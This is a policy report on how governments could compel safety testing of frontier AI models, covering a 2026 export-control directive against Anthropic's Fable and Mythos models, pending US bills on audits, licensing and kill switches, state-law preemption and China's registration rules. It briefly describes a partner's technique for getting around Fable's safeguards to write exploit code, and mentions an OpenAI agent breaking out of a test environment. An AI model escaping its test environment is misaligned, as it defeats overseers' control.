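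The order's text supports the administration's position, since a developer that refuses a review breaks no rule and faces no fine under the order. The clause on licensing provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already had. The administration could therefore use export controls without contradicting the order, though the think tank calls them a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The clause also gives companies much less protection than it seems to, because it doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under another law.

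The GPT-5.6 release looks a good deal like licensing. OpenAI had finished the model and wanted to release it to everyone, but it held back because the government asked, and launched broadly after the government agreed. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware said the government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. If that is accurate, the White House's denial is wrong at least in this case.

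Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it was not simply reacting to that withdrawal. OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was sensible for a model this good at hacking, although Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". No public document shows that anyone threatened the company, but officials hardly needed to, because Anthropic had lost its two best products only two weeks earlier.

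So the government does seem to have exercised approval over GPT-5.6. It is much less certain that this has become a system, because the public evidence is mainly two episodes in one month. Later models may have gone through the same process or avoided it, and outsiders can't tell while the framework and results are secret.

A formal license might give developers more protection, because the law would normally set a standard, require officials to explain a refusal, and let the company appeal to a court. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could favor a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party's committee early access to a model and not the other's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the order's text would not prevent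 it. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the restrictions themselves. He warned in June that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The order would allow a delay of twelve days or of several months, and his argument is weaker for the shorter delay.

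## Which existing powers could a government use to force testing?

Executive Order 14409 does not let officials force a developer to test anything, so an administration would need an older statute to do that. Suppose officials fear that Marlow 5 gives novices dangerous help with pathogens, and Marlow won't cooperate. They might want Marlow's existing results, access to the model, a new trial with novices, or a halt to the release. Existing law gives them a fair chance of getting the results, and the Commerce Department used export law to halt a release in June 2026. A statute that would let them order the trial is much harder to find.

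*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of US law by the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that existing powers could not support a full licensing system for frontier models, though several could support part of one.

| Power | What officials could get | What they must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information, including test results | That they need it to administer the Act | Needs periodic renewal by Congress |
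| Federal contracts | Any test the contract specifies | A link to efficient government purchasing | A company can refuse the contract |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Information; audits through settlements | Nothing for an industry study; deception or unfair harm for a lawsuit | Protects consumers, not national security |
| Emergency economic powers | Conditions or a ban on dealings with foreigners | A national emergency that arises largely abroad | Exempts "informational materials" |
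| Atomic Energy Act | A court order against disclosure | That the information concerns nuclear weapons or materials | Does not cover other dangers |
| Export controls | A halt to exports without a license | A risk of military or weapons use abroad, or a technology essential to national security | Using a model remotely may not be an export |

### Getting results that already exist

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President direct industry for the national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, and the Biden administration relied on this section for its 2023 reporting duty. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department had previously used the section mostly for one-off surveys of particular industries. A permanent reporting duty was unusual, but the institute finds the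 main public arguments against its legality weak.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more doubtful. They argue that section 705 belongs to a part of the Act that mainly helps officials administer the rest, and that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit that role. The two views are easier to reconcile if demands for records are considered separately from demands for the model. A subpoena for Marlow's existing test reports looks like an ordinary demand for records. To get the model, officials would probably have to argue that it is company property and that sending it prompts is a form of inspection, which would be a much bolder reading of the Act.

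The government's power to make demands under section 705 of the Defense Production Act also lapses unless Congress extends it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service (CRS), 2026) notes that the last extension, in December 2025, ran only to 30 September 2026. A House committee approved a renewal bill 41 to 0 in April, according to the CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

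The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, has a similar power that does not expire. It can make companies supply confidential information for an industry study without accusing them of anything.

### Getting a new test

The most direct way for a government to require testing is to make it a condition of buying from the developer. The President can attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, a standard that courts apply leniently. A contract could require an outside audit of every frontier model before release, including models the government never uses. It could also bar contractors from dealing with developers that refuse audits. The Institute for Law & AI calls this second condition aggressive but expects it would survive in court.

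Marlow could still turn the contract down. Officials could also use their purchasing power for purposes other than testing. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms barring domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

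The FTC can also sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices. If Marlow advertised a novice trial that it never ran, the deception case would be simple. If Marlow just tested badly, the FTC would have to show that consumers would likely suffer a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh. Most of the agency's data-security cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. A few settlements over illegally collected data required companies to delete models. The FTC might get Marlow to adopt a testing program through a similar settlement, but it would first need a plausible case.

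The government could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President declare an emergency that arises largely abroad and then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving foreigners. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could require safety evaluations before an American developer sells subscriptions overseas. A developer that sold only at home would escape the requirement, though few could afford to give up foreign sales. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject using the Act to impose a general review system on American companies.

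### Stopping a model

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret even if a private person worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order that temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government could seek a similar order against a developer whose model revealed such designs. The Act doesn't cover pathogens or hacking. It also makes it harder for developers to test models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, because a tester without clearance can't lawfully see the classified answers needed to grade a model's response.

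Export controls cover a wide range of technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a license for certain exports. BIS does not have to publish the letter or follow the usual rulemaking process. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia.

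### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

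Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that an expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

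The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, given by David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

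Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

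This comparison is good evidence that the output Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous. It doesn't rule out that someone could extend the technique to reach the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos, which is presumably what officials feared. But the government published no evaluation to support that fear, and it took no action against comparable models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

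### How a license became leverage

Commerce relaxed the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos after finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

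By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The company reported that the classifier worked in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the testing.

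*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed broader conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that he wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

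Export law lets officials withhold a license, but it does not authorize them to order an evaluation or set a standard for safeguards. Still, a company that must go without its best products while it waits has a strong reason to offer whatever might get the license granted. In 18 days the government obtained a new safeguard, a test of it and promises about later models. California could not have demanded any of these under SB 53.

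This has serious weaknesses as a way to get models tested, though. The government acted after release, based on one company's report about a competitor's product. If Marlow received such a letter, it would have no published criteria to test against and could only ask officials what they wanted. Anthropic's promises are also hard to enforce without threatening another shutdown, a disproportionate response to a late test report.

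### Would the directive survive in court?

The hardest question for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009 to 2014, which say that remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

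The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories could use access to distill Fable into their own models, which might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build or use hacking tools. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but the letter named whole models. Commerce could most easily defend a control on the weights. Such a control would affect foreign employees at Anthropic but not the public, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

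The directive also seems too broad for its stated purpose. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the license requirement covered every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond what both the export control and emergency powers statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

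Legion could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A power to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users would plausibly qualify. The government would respond that Congress authorized controls on emerging technologies and that judges should defer on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would lose, because commentators had wrongly predicted a quick end to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. But deference has limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers statute did not authorize Trump's tariffs, and three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

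Free speech claims depend on what the government restricts. In the 1990s, courts treated source code as protected expression and struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection because nobody can read them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still treat limits on open release or online access as a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). An order that only required a developer to run a test and report the result would raise a smaller problem, since it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing.

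The lack of published standards has drawn the most political criticism. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he used and whether he evaluated other models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether he followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. The objection may carry less weight in court than it deserves, because the Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review for arbitrary agency action. It would matter more in a free speech case, where judges expect permit systems to have definite standards. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it, so every developer would know which models need a license.

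The courts may never settle these questions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires licenses for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule regulates remote use by controlling physical exports, which avoids the weakest part of the June directive.

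Britain has a power that is broader as written. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take any specified steps the minister considers necessary for national security. If a chatbot company counted as such an operator, which is far from certain, the minister could arguably order it to run a test or admit government testers. The order would normally be secret, like Lutnick's letter, but it would have to be proportionate, and a current or former senior judge would have to approve it before it took effect.

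## What would the bills in Congress require?

Congress could settle most of the doubts about the June directive by passing a law that sets out who tests a model and who may stop it. Members have proposed several bills, which differ on both points. As far as public records show, no committee or chamber had passed any of them by early December 2026. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

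### A government test

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) comes closest to what most people would call a mandatory safety test. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, regardless of revenue, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release the model, even as a free download, without meeting these requirements. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

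The hypothetical Marlow 5 would fall under the bill as soon as training began. The department's red team would attack the model with techniques at least as good as those expected of real attackers, and Marlow would get a formal report. If the report confirmed the 25-point uplift on pathogens, Marlow could still release the model the next day, because the bill makes release conditional on taking part in the program but sets no pass mark.

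The bill is less clear about whether Marlow would have to wait for the report, because it doesn't define "participate" or give the department a deadline. Marlow could release the model during testing if handing it over is enough, but if the tests must be completed first, a backlog at the department could delay a harmless model for months. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money, so a backlog is quite likely. The blog also calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to turn into active regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization.

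One advantage of a government test is that the developer can't choose an easy one. Another is that the Energy Department has staff cleared to see nuclear weapons secrets, who could grade a model's answers on bomb design. The main disadvantage is that the test's value depends on how well one agency does the work, which critics outside government couldn't easily check because much of the testing would be classified.

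### Private verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would leave most of the checking to private firms. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also added audits by "independent verification organizations", which CAISI would license, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the audits would have happened twice a year.

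The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised against passing it without narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors rewrote it and in July introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. It has three tiers of duties, all for developers of models above 10^26 operations:

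| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a framework; have a yearly audit of compliance with it; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

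The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with few customers, which California's revenue test can miss. Suppose Marlow has spent $3 billion on AI in three years. It would count as large, so an auditor would check each year whether it had followed its own framework. It would also have less freedom in writing that framework, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. A promise that experts will "consider the available evidence" might no longer be enough. The Under Secretary could perhaps require a novice trial, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow.

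Only the very large developers would face someone who judges whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier would have to decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws have no standard like this, but it could turn out to be very permissive. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm exceeds the benefit only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above:

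$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 5 percent

A verifier who used these figures could approve a model with a 4 percent chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster.

The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the developer's response is enough. The bill doesn't expressly require developers to follow a verifier's recommendations, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. It also doesn't expressly require verifiers to test the model, but many would probably do some testing because they need a plan listing their benchmarks and methods to get a license.

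None of this would have to happen before a release. A company could launch a model a week after one report and five months before the next, unless the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment. If the verifier decided that the new model invalidated its last verdict, it would have to report this within seven days.

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors this approach because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into law, such as the compute threshold in the state laws, go out of date. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient to win business. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the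 developer ignored the warning. That should deter carelessness about frequent, visible failures. It would work less well for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could stay in business for many years before one occurred.

### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model before defending the decision in court. The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a verifier that found one would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The power would cover frontier developers of every size and apply to development and internal use as well as release.

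Suppose the Secretary learns of Marlow 5's pathogen results and issues a provisional order on 1 March. Marlow would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. It would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary's decision could come as late as 10 April, and the order would lapse on 15 April. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only based on new findings. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

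Marlow couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable for 18 days in June 2026, and under this bill a similar shutdown could be over before a judge looked at the evidence. Still, if Fable is above the 10^26 threshold, Anthropic would have been better off under the bill, because it could have demanded a hearing, seen the information the government relied on, and made the Secretary show that adequate evidence supported the order.

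The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A risk can be present for years even if no one expects harm soon. Read literally, the bill might let the Secretary use the same evidence to suspend Marlow 5 on the day of its release or two years later.

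The bill would also make this section the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would not entirely rule out another directive like the one in June. Commerce justified that directive partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the new directive.

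In October, Politico published a proposed bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model, and outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

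Anthropic has an obvious interest in this proposal because it lost its best products as a result of a government letter. The proposal is still reasonable, because the government published so little evidence for that letter. Requiring a judge's approval needn't cause a dangerous delay, since courts can issue temporary orders within a day. Evidence is a harder problem, because much of it would be inside the company, and officials would depend on the developer or on evaluators they had not licensed to provide it. A court requirement would therefore be much safer in a bill that also gave the government regular access to test results.

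A third approach would require a "kill switch" rather than testing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would apply this requirement to the most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Companies could pay up to $2 million a day for not having a switch and up to $20 million for ignoring an order. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which models and incidents the bill covers.

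A shutdown switch would be useful against an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, as an OpenAI agent had done shortly before. It would do little about the pathogen, because shutting down a model doesn't take back the instructions it has already given. Without tests, officials might not know they had a reason to use the switch.

### The later plans

Two more proposals came out in the autumn, both without bill text. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and both the government and outside groups would test the models continuously (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A committee aide suggested that government experts should test for biological and nuclear weapons, while outside testers could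 check whether agents deceive their operators or escape test environments. This division makes sense because the weapons tests need classified knowledge, while the agent tests mostly need technical skill.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check of developers' work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Republican, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her statement suggests a check before release but doesn't specify who would have to be satisfied.

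| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Before release? | Who may stop a model | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Developer must take part first; no pass mark | Nobody because of a bad result | At least $1 million a day | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, yearly auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Developer's risk assessments published by release; verifier on its own schedule | Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for violating an emergency order | Overrides some |
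| Lieu–Moran bill | No capability test reported | Kill switch required | Homeland Security, in emergencies | Up to $2 million or $20 million a day | No override reported |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside testers | Continuous; no release rule reported | Undecided | Undecided | No override reported |
| SAFE AI outline | An outside check, in a form still to be settled | Apparently, before wide use | Federal government, in emergencies | Civil penalties | Leaves states free to go further |

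Some members of Congress doubt that any test is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

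### Arguments over how much to require

Safety groups mainly object to letting companies write the rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also want models examined before companies use them internally. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and verifiers would look at internal use. But the developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, subject to those requirements. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a mixed verdict on the bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

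Some in the industry worry that the audits would go too far. The Washington Examiner quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The concern is serious, because a verifier with access to everything could leak trade secrets or model weights. The FRONTIER Act lets the largest companies impose security rules on verifiers, but the rules must be narrow, and the verifier must disclose any restriction that materially limits its work. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill affects only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. This is mostly right, although a startup that trained a model above the threshold would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

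Opponents of regulation think even this is too much. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But China requires providers of many public AI services to test and register them before launch, which weakens his comparison. Johnson's concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody has published a good estimate of what continuous verification would cost or how long it would delay releases. However, the auditors' fees would be a small part of the budget for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years.

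### Preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused at least as much conflict as the testing duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill that autumn, then dropped the idea. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

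Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them, and called for a bill to override such laws. The order didn't override any law itself, because a president can't cancel a state statute. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later and is still in force.

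A lawsuit against SB 53 would be difficult to win. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but SB 53 treats California and out-of-state companies alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The government could also argue that existing federal rules preempt SB 53, but there are hardly any federal rules on frontier models. A free speech claim might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies. California could reply that a summary of a safety test is closer to an ordinary product disclosure than to an opinion about hate speech.

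Only Congress can remove this uncertainty. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 took a similar approach. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said that these included a California law on disclosing training data, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into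 a maximum one. According to Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July.

The new clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it predates the bill, but the sponsors' summary names the three states' frontier laws as the target.

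The clause might not cover state laws that order developers to run their own tests or ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because such laws are not obviously about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. New York might therefore lose its transparency rules but remain free to restore the release ban it dropped in March. Developers would argue that Congress can't have intended this, and could cite another passage that protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. A court might well agree with them. The clause would almost certainly block the independent testing that California's advisers recommended in November, but it might still let the state order a shutdown, which they also recommended.

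States might also be unable to cover models that the federal bill leaves out. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that. If California required incident reports for those models, the clause would probably block it, because the ban on state incident reporting applies to any "AI model". Congress would have to pass another law to cover the smaller models.

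There is a good case for one national rule, because three states already have different incident deadlines and audit duties, and a model released in one is usually available in all of them. Developers might also take a single expert office more seriously than fifty attorneys general. A national rule could still be a minimum that states can add to, as in the SAFE AI outline, and the safety groups asked for the same in their letter. But developers would then still face different rules in different states, which many of them want Congress to end. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law that requires testing will probably need support from both sides of this dispute.

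## What do China, South Korea and other countries require?

Unlike any American state, China generally bars companies from offering a new chatbot to the public until they have tested the model and the authorities have registered it. But the tests mostly measure whether the model produces prohibited content. South Korea's law is closer to California's and has the same compute threshold, but its fines are much smaller. Few other countries have binding rules on advanced AI, and those rules mostly depend on how people use a system.

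### Who must register in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures' aims include national security and the public interest, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation.

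The first draft of China's rules would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). China already used this phrase for forums, livestreams and other services where people can air opinions or organize. In practice, regulators apply the requirement to almost any general chatbot open to the public.

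The measures don't apply to research, or to tools that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Marlow, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, could train Marlow 5 in Shanghai and let it run the company's experiments without an assessment under the measures. If the model broke out of its test environment during that work, it could do a lot of damage before the measures applied to it.

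### From self-assessment to the regulator's tests

A provider first assesses itself. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the 2024 predecessor of the current standard, required providers to do this and to submit the report when they registered. Providers send the report to the provincial office of the CAC, usually with their list of blocked keywords, their test questions and their rules for data labelers.

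Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC offices were putting batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and reviewing the training data. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. If the provincial office approves, the CAC in Beijing reviews the application and adds the service to a public list, which had about 300 entries by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

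The Interim Measures require an assessment and a filing but don't expressly require providers to wait for approval. Providers wait anyway, because regulators can shut down an unregistered service. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, calls the assessment a "pivotal step" in bringing a product to market.

Most of the penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law, as revised from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases for companies that fail to stop prohibited content. A large developer could easily pay that, so suspension is the greater threat. In 2024, a district regulator in Chongqing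 penalized a small company for offering access to ChatGPT without an assessment or registration.

### The standard and its pass marks

Providers now use the test in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix for reference. But the standard is meant to support registration, so a provider that ignored it would have to convince the regulator that another test was just as good.

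The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

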